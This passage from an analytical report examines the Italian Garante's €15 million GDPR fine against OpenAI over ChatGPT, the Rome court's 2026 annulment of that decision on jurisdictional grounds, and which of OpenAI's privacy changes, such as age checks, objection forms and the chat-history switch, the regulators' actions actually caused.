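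The Garante brought six charges. In decision no. 755 of 2 November 2024, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali upheld five of them:

| Breach | GDPR articles | When the Garante considered it complete | Fine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not reporting the data breach of March 2023 to the Garante | 33 | 23 March 2023 | €320,000 |
| No proof of having chosen a legal basis for training before launch | 5(2), 6 | 30 November 2022 | Part of €9 million |
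| Missing or unclear information for users and non-users | 5(1)(a), 12, 13 | 30 November 2022 | Part of €9 million |
| No check of users' ages or of parental permission | 24, 25(1) | 30 November 2022 | Part of €9 million |
| Not running the information campaign as ordered | 83(5)(e) | 15 May 2023 | €5.68 million |

The remaining charge concerned ChatGPT's false statements about people. The board considered this problem unresolved when Ireland's regulator became OpenAI's lead authority on 15 February 2024, so it passed the charge to that regulator. It kept the other five because it regarded them as finished before that date. The outcome of the later court case depended on whether the board was entitled to keep them.

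### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI argued that it had reported the data breach to the Irish authority, which had followed up with questions on 13 April 2023 and received answers two weeks later. The Garante held that the company had told the wrong regulator. But its board kept the fine for the breach small because it accepted that the breach was minor and that OpenAI had fixed it quickly and reported it to an authority.

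OpenAI repeated that European law had not applied when it collected its training data, and added that its privacy policy at launch had already named legitimate interest as the legal basis for improving the service. The Garante answered that the company had to prove its choice of legal basis and could produce no draft from before 24 February 2023. The finding was narrow because the board left Ireland to decide whether legitimate interest was valid. If OpenAI had written the February draft four months earlier, it could probably have answered most of this charge.

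The Garante's case was strongest on transparency. OpenAI said it had published more than 170 posts, papers and notices about its research since 2016. ChatGPT had also shown users a pop-up from the first day, warning that trainers might review their conversations. The board replied that ordinary people had no reason to look for research papers, and that almost every website uses the phrase "improving services", so users could not learn from it that a company was training an AI model on their chats. The board also found it contradictory for OpenAI to claim that ChatGPT's success had surprised it because it was a specialist research organisation, while expecting the general public to have read its publications.

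The Garante's legal case was weaker for non-users. Article 13 covers information that a company collects directly from a person, while Article 14 covers data it obtains elsewhere, such as text from the web. The Garante relied on Article 13 for both groups. In court, OpenAI also cited Article 14's exemption for cases where notifying everyone would take disproportionate effort. The exemption would probably not have helped, because OpenAI still had to make the information public and had left non-users out of its privacy policy.

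OpenAI denied that the law required age checks, and said that it did not aim ChatGPT at children and that it filtered harmful content for everyone. The Garante's answer relied partly on contract law. OpenAI's terms required users aged 13 to 17 to have a parent's permission, and the company used its contract with the user as the legal basis for running the service. Without any check, it could not show that its contracts with teenagers were valid. This was an indirect way to protect children, but it let the Garante avoid the question of whether the law requires age verification in general. The board dropped the part of the charge about children's consent under Article 8, which applies only when a company relies on consent.

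OpenAI also denied being at fault. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice had ruled that a regulator may fine a company under the GDPR only for an intentional or negligent breach. OpenAI said the Garante had shown neither intent nor negligence, because the company had never planned a major consumer product and had improved its practices as the user base grew. The board called the negligence serious and treated this explanation as evidence of it, because a company must comply before it starts using people's data, whether or not the product succeeds.

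This reasoning would have mattered if a court had considered the merits of the fine. Days before the Rome judgment, a court in Luxembourg annulled a €746 million fine against Amazon because the regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The Garante had at least discussed fault at length.

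### How the Garante reached €15 million

OpenAI reported worldwide turnover of $1.03 billion (about €948 million) for 2023, so both percentage ceilings were higher than the fixed amounts. It risked a fine of up to about €37.9 million for each of the more serious breaches and up to about €19 million for not reporting the data breach.

The Garante treated the breaches on legal basis, transparency and age checks as a single course of conduct, because all three concerned how OpenAI had launched ChatGPT. Under Article 83(3), the total fine for linked breaches may not exceed the maximum for the most serious one, in this case transparency. The board assessed the other two breaches separately and added the amounts together.

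The board rated the launch breaches as highly serious because they potentially affected the whole Italian population and concerned the core of OpenAI's business. It gave the company no credit for the breaches lasting only four months, since the halt order had ended them. It also held that launching without adequate safeguards had given OpenAI a competitive advantage. It did give the company credit for the new privacy notices, the age gate and steps to limit personal data in training.

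OpenAI had argued that it gained nothing from the breaches, and that nobody had complained to it or tried to exercise their rights during those four months. The lack of complaints is weak evidence that nobody was harmed, because most of the people concerned did not know that OpenAI had their data.

The total came to 1.58% of turnover. The decision gives no starting amount or weight for each factor, so an outsider cannot tell why the launch breaches cost €9 million rather than €5 million or €20 million. The split is also odd, because more than a third of the fine was for the mishandled campaign, almost 18 times the amount for failing to report the data breach that had started the case. Cross-Border Data Forum also questioned the proportionality of the total, which was close to France's €20 million fine on Clearview AI for collecting images of people's faces.

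The delay worked against OpenAI in one respect, because the percentage-based ceiling on the fine depends on turnover in the year before the decision. If the Garante had fined the company in 2023, it would have used turnover from 2022, when OpenAI had little revenue, so the fixed ceiling of €20 million would have applied.

Besides the fine, the Garante imposed a sanction under Italian law that it had never used before. OpenAI had to run a six-month campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet, explaining how ChatGPT works, how OpenAI collects data for training and how people can object or ask for erasure. The company had 60 days to submit a plan and 45 days to start the campaign after the Garante approved it. The campaign was longer than the one the two sides had failed to agree on in 2023, and the Garante again had to approve the content.

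The drafting was careless in places. In the formal order to pay, the board listed Article 32, on security, among the provisions OpenAI had violated, instead of Article 33, on reporting data breaches. OpenAI had never faced a charge under Article 32.

### A guarantee in place of payment

Italian law let OpenAI close the case by paying half the fine, €7.5 million, within 60 days. OpenAI instead asked the Tribunale di Roma, on ten grounds, to annul the fine and the campaign order, or at least reduce the fine.

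On 21 March 2025 the court noted that filing the case had automatically suspended the campaign order. It also suspended the fine while the case was pending, on condition that OpenAI obtain a guarantee for the full €15 million from a major bank or insurer within 60 days. The guarantee had to be payable on first demand, meaning the guarantor must pay when asked, without first disputing whether the debt is due. OpenAI provided one dated 22 May 2025.

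For ten months, the guarantee gave the Italian state a way to collect the money without help from American courts. OpenAI accepted this because it wanted to contest the fine without paying first. A company with no European business to protect could have ignored both the fine and the court.

### How the court reasoned

On 18 March 2026 Judge Damiana Colla annulled the decision in full and cancelled the guarantee. She upheld OpenAI's first ground, that the Garante had no power to decide the case by November 2024. Her reasoning ran as follows:

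1. OpenAI's use of data is cross-border, so the one-stop shop applies if the company has an establishment in the EU.
2. The GDPR does not specify what happens if a company acquires an establishment while a case is under way. The judge turned to Opinion 8/2019, which the EDPB had adopted at the request of the French and Swedish regulators. She accepted that it is not binding legislation but treated it as an authoritative guide.
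3. In that opinion, the EDPB wrote that a company that creates an EU establishment during a case gains the benefit of the one-stop shop. The national authority must then transfer any pending case to the lead authority.
4. The cut-off is the final decision. Once an authority has adopted one, a later change of establishment does not affect its power. The Garante had lawfully opened its case in January 2024, but had not decided it by 15 February.
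5. No exception applied. The case was not confined to Italy, the Garante was not taking an urgent provisional measure, and Ireland had not declined to act.

The Garante should therefore have sent the whole file to the Irish regulator in February 2024, which would have continued the case in cooperation with the other regulators concerned.

The Garante had argued that the EDPB's rule covered only breaches still under way when the establishment was set up. It cited the opinion's statement that the questions at issue concern "mainly" continuing or repeated breaches. Judge Colla answered that "mainly" does not mean "only". In her view, the EDPB was pointing out that a company is more likely to move during a long breach than a short one, and had not excluded finished breaches whose cases were still open.

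She also had practical objections. Lawyers often disagree about whether a breach is finished or continuing, so the Garante's test would make it uncertain who may act. It would also force a court to examine the breach itself before deciding whether the regulator could investigate it. Finally, it would split a single case between two authorities, as happened when the Garante sent the accuracy charge to Ireland and kept the rest.

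The practical objections are stronger than the argument about the word. According to the same paragraph of the opinion, an establishment can change only if the breaches take place over a period of time. This seems to assume that the breach is still going on when the company moves, which fits the Garante's reading at least as well. Cross-Border Data Forum pointed out that the EDPB's ChatGPT task force also wrote, in a footnote to its 2024 report, that authorities should transfer pending cases about continuing breaches. The judge did not discuss that footnote.

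But the Garante had weakened its own argument by writing both that the failure to inform people was complete on 30 November 2022 and that it had lasted until 30 March 2023. These claims conflict, because a breach completed in an instant cannot also last four months. The Garante would have done better to argue only that these breaches had ended before OpenAI came to Ireland, however long they had lasted.

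The Garante also argued that the rules in force at the time of a breach should decide who may punish it. The judge replied that the facts had changed, not the rules. In support, she cited other regulators' decisions to send their own OpenAI files to Ireland.

Her last argument is the least convincing, and her conclusion doesn't need it. She cited two rulings by Italy's highest court, the Corte di Cassazione, in which the Garante's power depended on the foreign company having a presence in Italy. Taken literally, the rulings would mean the Garante could not have acted against OpenAI in 2023 either, although she accepted that it had lawfully opened the case before Ireland took the lead.

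### What the judgment left undecided

The judge did not examine OpenAI's other nine grounds, so no court has ruled on when the GDPR began to apply to ChatGPT, whether OpenAI should have notified the Garante of the data breach, or whether its privacy policy, legal basis and lack of age checks broke the law. She also did not decide whether the €15 million fine was too high. She ordered each side to bear its own costs because the questions were new and she had not reached the merits.

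OpenAI's law firm, Wilson Sonsini, presented the result as a victory in *OpenAI Prevails in Landmark Italian AI and GDPR Enforcement Case* (2026). The company won everything it asked for, but the judge did not clear it of the breaches. Cross-Border Data Forum had doubts about the size of the fine but still considered the underlying findings difficult to contest.

The two 2023 orders, which OpenAI had not challenged, were not before the court. The Garante issued both long before 15 February 2024, so the court's reasoning gives no reason to doubt the regulator's power to issue them. Oddly, the order to run a campaign is still lawful and in force, even though the penalty for not following it is gone.

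### One enforcer or a way out

The judgment helps companies and regulators because a single date now decides who handles a case. The Italian law firm Advant Nctm concluded in *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority's Order* (2026) that the allegations remain open and will presumably be dealt with in Ireland. The firm also advised AI companies to treat the choice of country, and the speed of recognition there, as a way to manage legal risk.

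Theodore Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, and Giulio Monga, an Italian data protection lawyer, argued in *Establish, Then Escape?* that the judge had taken power away from Italy without showing that Ireland had acquired it. OpenAI's breaches at launch came before it had any establishment in Ireland. If the Irish authority's power depends on that establishment, it may not cover those breaches, in which case nobody can punish them. Christakis and Monga suggested that the EU's Court of Justice should settle the question.

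Christakis and Monga illustrate the danger with DeepSeek, which about a dozen European authorities were investigating separately because it had no EU establishment. If DeepSeek opened an office and had it recognised a month before one of them issued a fine, that fine and all the other pending cases would fail. PPC Land (2026) wrote that any foreign AI company could do the same.

It is not certain that the law has this gap. In Opinion 8/2019, the EDPB wrote that the evidence a national authority has gathered remains valid and that the new lead authority can use it. The Garante itself quoted this passage. The EDPB also chose the final decision as the cut-off partly to avoid cases where no authority considers itself in charge. It evidently expected the new authority to take over the old case, though it did not explain how this would work for a breach that ended before the company arrived.

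Escaping by opening an office also has drawbacks. The office has to be genuine and, under the EDPB's 2024 opinion, must take the decisions about personal data. The company also comes under a permanent European regulator. Dublin would be an odd place for DeepSeek to seek protection, because in 2025 the Irish authority fined TikTok €530 million over its transfers of European data to China.

Moving a case to Dublin does not necessarily end it, because the Irish authority has used other methods against AI developers. After talks with the authority, Meta agreed in June 2024 to pause its plans to train on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. It resumed almost a year later with clearer notices and better ways to object. In August 2024 the authority asked the Irish High Court to stop X using European users' posts to train its chatbot Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently.

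Both of those cases concerned future training, however, and neither led to a penalty for past conduct. In June 2026, PPC Land still counted the annulled Italian decision as the only final sanction for a generative AI launch, so Ireland had evidently not issued one against OpenAI by then. That count omits the Garante's €5 million fine against Luka, the company behind Replika. The allegations about ChatGPT's launch were already more than three years old, and the practical effect so far has been closer to the critics' account than to the tidy transfer the judge described.

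The ruling may also help Luka challenge its fine. If a court accepts that Luka was genuinely established in the Netherlands, the reasoning in the OpenAI case would probably apply to Luka too.

It is unclear whether the Rome judgment will stand. The Garante received the result on 19 March 2026 but could not yet assess an appeal because the court had not released its reasons. These became public on 28 May, and in June PPC Land wrote that the regulator could still appeal to the Corte di Cassazione. No appeal has been reported since, though the Garante could have filed one without announcing it.

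### South Korea's small fine

The Garante could have avoided part of this dispute by deciding the simpler charges sooner. It knew by May 2023 how OpenAI had handled the data breach, and by late June it had rejected the company's plans for the campaign. Neither charge depended on how OpenAI had trained its models. Instead, the regulator waited until 20 days before Ireland took the lead and brought all six charges together. OpenAI had given some warning of the change by publishing a new privacy policy on 15 December 2023 that was to take effect on 15 February.

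South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission handled the same data breach differently. On 27 July 2023, four months after the incident, it fined OpenAI 3.6 million won, about $2,800, for not reporting the breach within 24 hours. The breach had affected 687 users in South Korea, more than the 440 in Italy. The commission did not find that OpenAI had neglected its security duties, and it made recommendations to address its wider concerns about ChatGPT.

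The Italian fine for the same failure was €320,000, more than a hundred times larger than the Korean fine, and it came 15 months later. The Korean fine was far too small to influence a company of OpenAI's size, but the Korean commission had a finished decision on a point that was easy to prove, and no other authority could take over the case. An early Italian decision limited to the data breach and the campaign could have carried a much larger fine than the Korean one, and under the Rome court's rule, OpenAI's later move to Ireland would not have affected that decision.

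## Judging which measures changed OpenAI's practices

OpenAI never had to pay the Italian fine, but ChatGPT still checks ages in Italy, and people in Europe can still object to training on their data. Both arrangements date from the months after the halt, though that timing alone does not show that the Garante caused everything OpenAI changed in 2023. In 2026, Cross-Border Data Forum came close to giving the regulator full credit when it listed the privacy notice, the training opt-out, the age checks and the company's European presence, and concluded that "none of that would have happened on a voluntary basis".

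OpenAI gave a different account. Mira Murati, its chief technology officer, said that the privacy setting the company had just launched did not result from the Italian ban (Dastin and Tong, 2023, *OpenAI rolls out 'incognito mode' on ChatGPT*).

Neither account holds for every measure. The halt cannot have led OpenAI to establish a European presence, for example, because the company incorporated its Irish subsidiary six days before the Garante's order.

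### Four tests of cause

A regulator caused a change if the company would not otherwise have made it, or would have made it later. Nobody can observe what OpenAI would have done without the Italian order, so the evidence is indirect. Four tests are useful, though none is enough alone.

Timing is the easiest evidence to check. A change that came before the regulator acted cannot have been caused by that action. A later change may still be a coincidence, especially at a company that was releasing new features every few weeks. Timing is stronger evidence when the change comes just before a deadline, as OpenAI's choice of an age verification supplier did.

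Another test is how closely the change matches the regulator's wording. A match on a general aim is weak evidence, since any company might offer an opt-out. Evidence is stronger when the match is on a specific step the company had no obvious reason to take on its own, such as writing a notice for people who have never used its product.

If a company makes a change only in the regulator's own country, that is strong evidence that the regulator caused it. A worldwide change could still be a response to the regulator, because a company may find one version cheaper to run than two.

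Finally, the company may have planned the change before the regulator acted. A dated document is better evidence of this than a later recollection, and a statement that hurts the company's case is better evidence than one that helps it. OpenAI gave much of its evidence in 2024 while defending itself against a fine, when it could gain by showing that it had acted early or that it had cooperated.

### What OpenAI had done before the halt

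OpenAI had taken several steps on privacy before Italy's halt on 30 March 2023, so the halt did not cause them. Its lawyers had been documenting its legal basis since 11 January, and its privacy policy had mentioned legitimate interests since 14 March. According to OpenAI's defence, as summarised by the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, users could also keep their chats out of training, at launch by asking support staff and from February 2023 through an online form. The Garante found these steps inadequate, but it did not treat the dates as invented.

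European law may still have caused the changes that the Italian order did not. A company has little reason to write a legitimate interest assessment except to satisfy the GDPR or Britain's version of it, so OpenAI was probably responding to the law in January, before any regulator had publicly acted on ChatGPT. The Garante's halt of Replika on 2 February could also have alerted OpenAI's lawyers, but they had started work three weeks earlier, and there is no evidence that the halt affected the February form.

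The March privacy policy is also the best available evidence of what OpenAI would have done without pressure from regulators. OpenAI's lawyers had been working on European compliance for two months, and the company was revising the policy anyway, but the new version was only in English and did not mention people who had never used ChatGPT. The company also had no age check at sign-up. It might have fixed these problems later, but it had not used this good opportunity to do so.

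### The tests applied

The table applies the four tests to seven changes. The first six relate to the Garante's conditions for reopening ChatGPT, and the last to the Canadian investigation.

| Change | Timing | Match with the regulator's wording | Reach | Earlier plans | Judgement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opt-out from training on chats | Available on request from launch; online form from February 2023 | Close, but the form already existed | Not only Europe; Canadians had a form too | Yes | OpenAI's own measure; the Garante made it easier to find |
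| Chat-history switch | 25 April 2023, two weeks after the conditions | Partial | Worldwide | Murati said yes; no dated document | Probably planned; the halt may have hastened it |
| Objection form covering web text | By 28 April 2023, two days before the deadline | Close | Europe | None known | The Garante caused it |
| Notice to non-users | April 2023 | Close | Worldwide | Research papers only | The Garante caused it |
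| Declared legal basis for training | Mentioned on 14 March; stated clearly by 28 April | Exact on dropping contract | Europe | Yes, from 11 January | OpenAI chose it; the Garante made it explicit |
| Age checks | Age gate on 28 April; verification supplier on 29 September 2023 | Close on verification, looser on the gate | Italy | None known before the halt | The Garante caused them |
| Training-data filter | During the Canadian investigation; exact date unknown | Fits the criticism that OpenAI collected too much | Worldwide | A weaker filter for chats | Unclear; probably several causes |

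The age checks are the clearest case of a measure that changed OpenAI's practices. OpenAI limited them to Italy, introduced verification around the deadline and said that no law required it, so it probably had not been planning them. The Garante found that OpenAI had committed itself to considering age checks only after the order of 11 April. That is slightly overstated, because the company wrote on 5 April that it was looking into them, but this was still six days after the halt.

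The evidence that the Garante's intervention led to the objection form for people mentioned in web text is nearly as clear. At the 2024 hearing, OpenAI confirmed that non-users originally had no way to opt out and that it created one after the Garante intervened. This admission is credible because it weakened OpenAI's own argument that it had respected people's rights from the start.

The Garante clearly caused OpenAI to introduce the form, but it is much less clear how many people the form has helped. Lewis Silkin (2023), a British law firm, found in May that the link to the form worked, but remarked that whether anything happened inside the system after an objection was "another matter". Canada's regulators later found that OpenAI acted only on requests it could match to the person making them.

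The Garante was also responsible for the notice to non-users, although OpenAI published it worldwide. The Garante required an explanation addressed to the people whose data OpenAI had collected, including their rights. OpenAI pointed out that its research papers had described its use of public internet text since 2019, but a technical paper on GPT-2 does not provide that explanation. In April 2023, OpenAI added a link at the top of its privacy policy to a plain article on how it developed its models. Offering the article in every country took almost no extra effort, so its worldwide publication is weak evidence that OpenAI had planned it independently.

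The opt-out from training on chats shows how a regulator's list of measures can overstate its influence. In its press release of 28 April, which Paganini reproduced, the Garante said OpenAI had "implemented a form" for European users to keep their chats out of training, but a form for this had been online since February. IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* distinguished between the "greater visibility" OpenAI had promised for its user opt-out form and the new form it had promised for people in the EU. In its 2024 decision, the Garante made the smaller claim that its intervention had made objecting easier.

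The Garante got OpenAI to disclose its legal basis for training more clearly but did not change the basis itself. OpenAI had settled on legitimate interest by February, and the Garante left the choice to it. By 28 April OpenAI plainly told users which legal basis covered training, which they could not have worked out from the March policy.

### The chat-history switch

On 25 April 2023, three days before ChatGPT returned to Italy, OpenAI added a "Chat History & Training" switch to ChatGPT's settings. If a user turned it off, new conversations would not appear in the sidebar and OpenAI would not train on them. It would keep them for 30 days, review them only if it needed to check for abuse, and then delete them. Dastin and Tong reported that Nicholas Turley, the product officer, compared this to a web browser's incognito mode.

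There is a straightforward case for crediting the Garante with the switch. Two weeks earlier, it had told OpenAI to give users an easily accessible way to object to training on their chats, and the switch did that better than a form on a help page. German authorities had also taken a step that week, according to Verdict, and France and Spain were already investigating, so OpenAI had strong reason to announce something.

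But there are three reasons to believe Murati, who said the switch came from months of work. First, OpenAI gave it to all users at once, whereas it limited other changes to Europe or Italy. Second, the announcement, OpenAI's *New ways to manage your data in ChatGPT*, also covered things the Garante had not asked for, including a tool for exporting data and a planned subscription for businesses. Third, OpenAI wrote to the Garante on 28 April to show that it had met the conditions, and the regulator's summary of that letter mentions the opt-out form for chats but not the switch, which would be odd if OpenAI had built the switch for the Garante.

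The design also suggests that it came from a product team. Users had to give up their chat history to opt out of training, which the Garante had not asked for and Canada's regulators later criticised.

The most likely explanation is that OpenAI was already working on the settings switch and the Italian case affected its release date by a few weeks at most. This is uncertain, because Murati had an interest in denying that a regulator had forced the company to act, OpenAI has published no dated plans, and a team could probably have built such a small feature in the 25 days since the halt began.

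### The training-data filter

The filter may be the most important change, but it is the hardest to attribute. OpenAI introduced it during the Canadian investigation and before replying to the regulators' preliminary report, so it may have started work on the filter before it saw any recommendation. The overview from the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada gives no date for the filter's introduction.

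Geographic reach is no help here. OpenAI trains one model for the whole world, so it could hardly filter the data for Canada alone.

The evidence of earlier plans is also mixed. OpenAI was already using Microsoft's Azure Cognitive Services to remove personal details from chats before training on them. This suggests it wanted cleaner data before Canada's regulators criticised it, but the older tool did not cover web text, which contained far more personal information. The important step was extending filtering to web text, which OpenAI did after repeated prompting. Japan's commission had asked for something similar in June 2023, and the European task force had written in May 2024 that deleting or anonymising personal data before training could help a company's legal case.

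OpenAI also had commercial reasons to build the filter, since a chatbot that repeats a stranger's phone number is embarrassing in any country and could lead to lawsuits. Regulators probably contributed to the filter, but nothing OpenAI has published shows that they were necessary or that Canada's investigation mattered more than the others.

### How much the halt cost

The Garante had real influence over the forms, the notice and the age checks, but OpenAI's revenue in Italy cannot have been the reason. When the company criticised its €15 million fine in December 2024, a spokesperson said the amount was "nearly 20 times the revenue we made in Italy during the relevant period", according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. That puts the revenue slightly above €0.75 million.

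OpenAI did not say what the relevant period was, and the Garante blacked out the Italian revenue in its published decision. The cost of four weeks without Italian customers depends heavily on the period, so the table calculates it under two assumptions, spreading the revenue evenly over the days when OpenAI was selling subscriptions in Italy.

| Assumed period | Days on sale in Italy | Revenue per day | Loss over 28 days |
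| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From the start of foreign sales to the halt (10 February to 31 March 2023) | 50 | €15,000 | €420,000 |
| The whole of 2023, the year on which the Garante based the fine | 297, leaving out the halt | About €2,500 | About €70,000 |

The shorter period is much more plausible. The figure the Garante blacked out covered January to March 2023, and OpenAI argued that its breaches had lasted only until March.

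The March data breach provides a rough check on whether the €0.75 million in total revenue from Italy was earned by the end of March or over all of 2023. The breach potentially exposed details of 1.2% of the Plus subscribers who were active over nine hours, including 440 people in Italy. If the bug affected Italians at the same rate as everyone else, about 37,000 subscribers were active there that day. At $20 a month, they would have paid about €0.7 million a month, which is consistent with the total being for the period to the end of March. If it had covered all of 2023, Italy would have had only about 4,000 subscribers, and the bug would have affected one in nine of them.

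The true loss was probably higher than €420,000, because subscriber numbers were growing. Security Affairs' *Italy’s Data Protection Authority temporarily blocks ChatGPT over privacy concerns* quotes an email in which OpenAI told customers that it was refunding those who had bought a subscription in March and pausing renewals. Refunding a full month's payments would have cost between €0.5 million and €0.7 million. Altogether, the halt probably cost OpenAI between €0.4 million and €1.5 million in subscriptions. Its average turnover in 2023 was €2.6 million a day.

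These rough estimates leave out sales to businesses that used OpenAI's models in their own products, which the halt did not necessarily stop. But no reasonable adjustment would make the Italian revenue lost in April 2023 important to a company that had just signed a deal with Microsoft reportedly worth $10 billion.

### Four explanations for OpenAI's response

If the immediate loss was so small, OpenAI must have had other reasons to put its top managers on a call with the Garante two days after offering to meet. Four plausible explanations predict different patterns of change.

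Losing the Italian market would have cost OpenAI much more than a month's subscriptions. Italy had 1.8 million monthly users in March 2023, and only about 2% of them were paying. The rest might have subscribed later or moved to a competitor. The risk of losing this revenue explains why OpenAI accepted requirements that applied only in Italy, such as the age gate, but not why it offered the objection form to people in every other EU country, who had not lost access.

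OpenAI had reason to fear that other countries would follow Italy. Within days, TechHQ's *Italy's ChatGPT ban attracts the attention of regulators around the world* (2023) reported that regulators elsewhere were paying attention, and any of the EU's 27 national authorities could have issued its own order. Italy has about 13% of the EU's population. If people in the other countries subscribed at the same rate, a halt across the EU would have cost OpenAI about €3.2 million every four weeks, or €42 million a year. Even without accounting for growth, this is more than the largest fine the Garante could have imposed for a single breach.

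This explanation fits very well with OpenAI offering the objection form across Europe. A single form could satisfy all the regulators, which mattered to a company with fewer than 400 employees that was answering requests from many of them at once. But fear must have had limits, because OpenAI did not extend age verification beyond Italy. It seems to have offered every European country what the GDPR clearly required and waited to see whether anyone else would ask for more.

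**Demands from business customers.** Companies worried that employees would paste confidential material into ChatGPT and that OpenAI would train on it. JPMorgan Chase restricted its staff's use of the chatbot in February 2023, more than a month before the halt. In *OpenAI takes privacy step by changing ChatGPT data settings*, TechTarget expected the chat-history switch to appeal to cautious organisations. OpenAI announced the switch together with a business subscription under which it would not train on customers' conversations by default. Microsoft was already offering ChatGPT to businesses, and Murati said this service would appeal to Microsoft's existing cloud customers.

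Business demand best explains the switch and OpenAI's decision on 1 March to stop training by default on data sent through its API. It does little to explain the other changes, because a bank buying a chatbot has no particular reason to care whether people mentioned on the web can object to training or whether 12-year-olds in Italy can open an account.

ChatGPT received bad publicity at the end of March. Fortune (2023) described a growing sense of panic about AI. On the day before the halt, Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and many others published an open letter asking OpenAI and its competitors to pause developing more powerful models for at least six months. On the day of the Garante's order, civil society groups in America and Europe called on regulators to act against OpenAI.

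Criticism without legal force seems to have had little effect on OpenAI's specific practices. The company did not announce a six-month pause, and ten days of news about the data breach did not lead it to rewrite its privacy policy or add an age gate. Publicity probably did affect how it presented its changes. Bloomberg News' *OpenAI offers new privacy options for ChatGPT* (2023) reported that OpenAI wanted people to feel more comfortable using the chatbot for all kinds of tasks, and a new privacy setting is a good way to get favourable coverage.

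The threat to future access in Italy and the risk of copycat orders are the most convincing explanations for the measures that the Garante clearly caused. They are hard to separate because OpenAI could reduce both by satisfying the same regulator. Neither depended on a fine, and the Garante had not yet brought any charges when OpenAI reopened ChatGPT.

### What lasted, and what competitors copied

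Most of the changes were still in place in 2026. OpenAI told the Garante in 2024 that the measures it had added after the regulator's intervention were now part of the company's structure, and this seems broadly true. It still relies on legitimate interest in Europe and still has an objection process there. Its article on how it develops its models is still published after several generations of them, and in May 2026 it promised Canada's regulators a fuller version. It now applies the filter to the training data for its current models.

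The age checks have also continued without their original supplier, and Italy still has its own rules. OpenAI has since begun estimating users' ages in other countries, but it announced this in September 2025, a few weeks after the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued the company. That lawsuit is a more likely cause than the Italian order, which was more than two years old and which OpenAI had never applied outside Italy.

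The chat-history switch has changed the most. Users can now keep their history and still opt out of training. By April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, ChatGPT could draw on all of a user's past conversations to personalise its replies. "Chat history", a label OpenAI had introduced to help people limit the use of their chats, had also become the name of a setting that controlled this personalisation. OpenAI still trains on consumers' chats unless they opt out.

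If competitors adopted the same measures without an order, the measures may have been good business or a common response to the law. This applies to the private chat mode. Shape of AI's *Incognito Mode*, a guide for software designers, credits ChatGPT with introducing it and notes that many other products now have one. Opt-outs from training on chats have also become common, but they don't always improve privacy. Anthropic, which develops the chatbot Claude, did not train on consumers' chats by default until August 2025. It then asked consumers to accept or refuse training, with the setting already switched on, so the opt-out came with more training on personal data.

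Ways to object to training on public posts spread differently. Meta improved its objection process while the Irish regulator was holding up its plans, so it was not acting freely. Neither was Google when it added controls to Bard before its European launch.

Italian-style age checks spread the least. Luka added an age gate to Replika because the Garante had halted the app. In July 2026, more than three years after complaining about ChatGPT's age checks, the Garante fined Character.AI's operator partly over the same problem.
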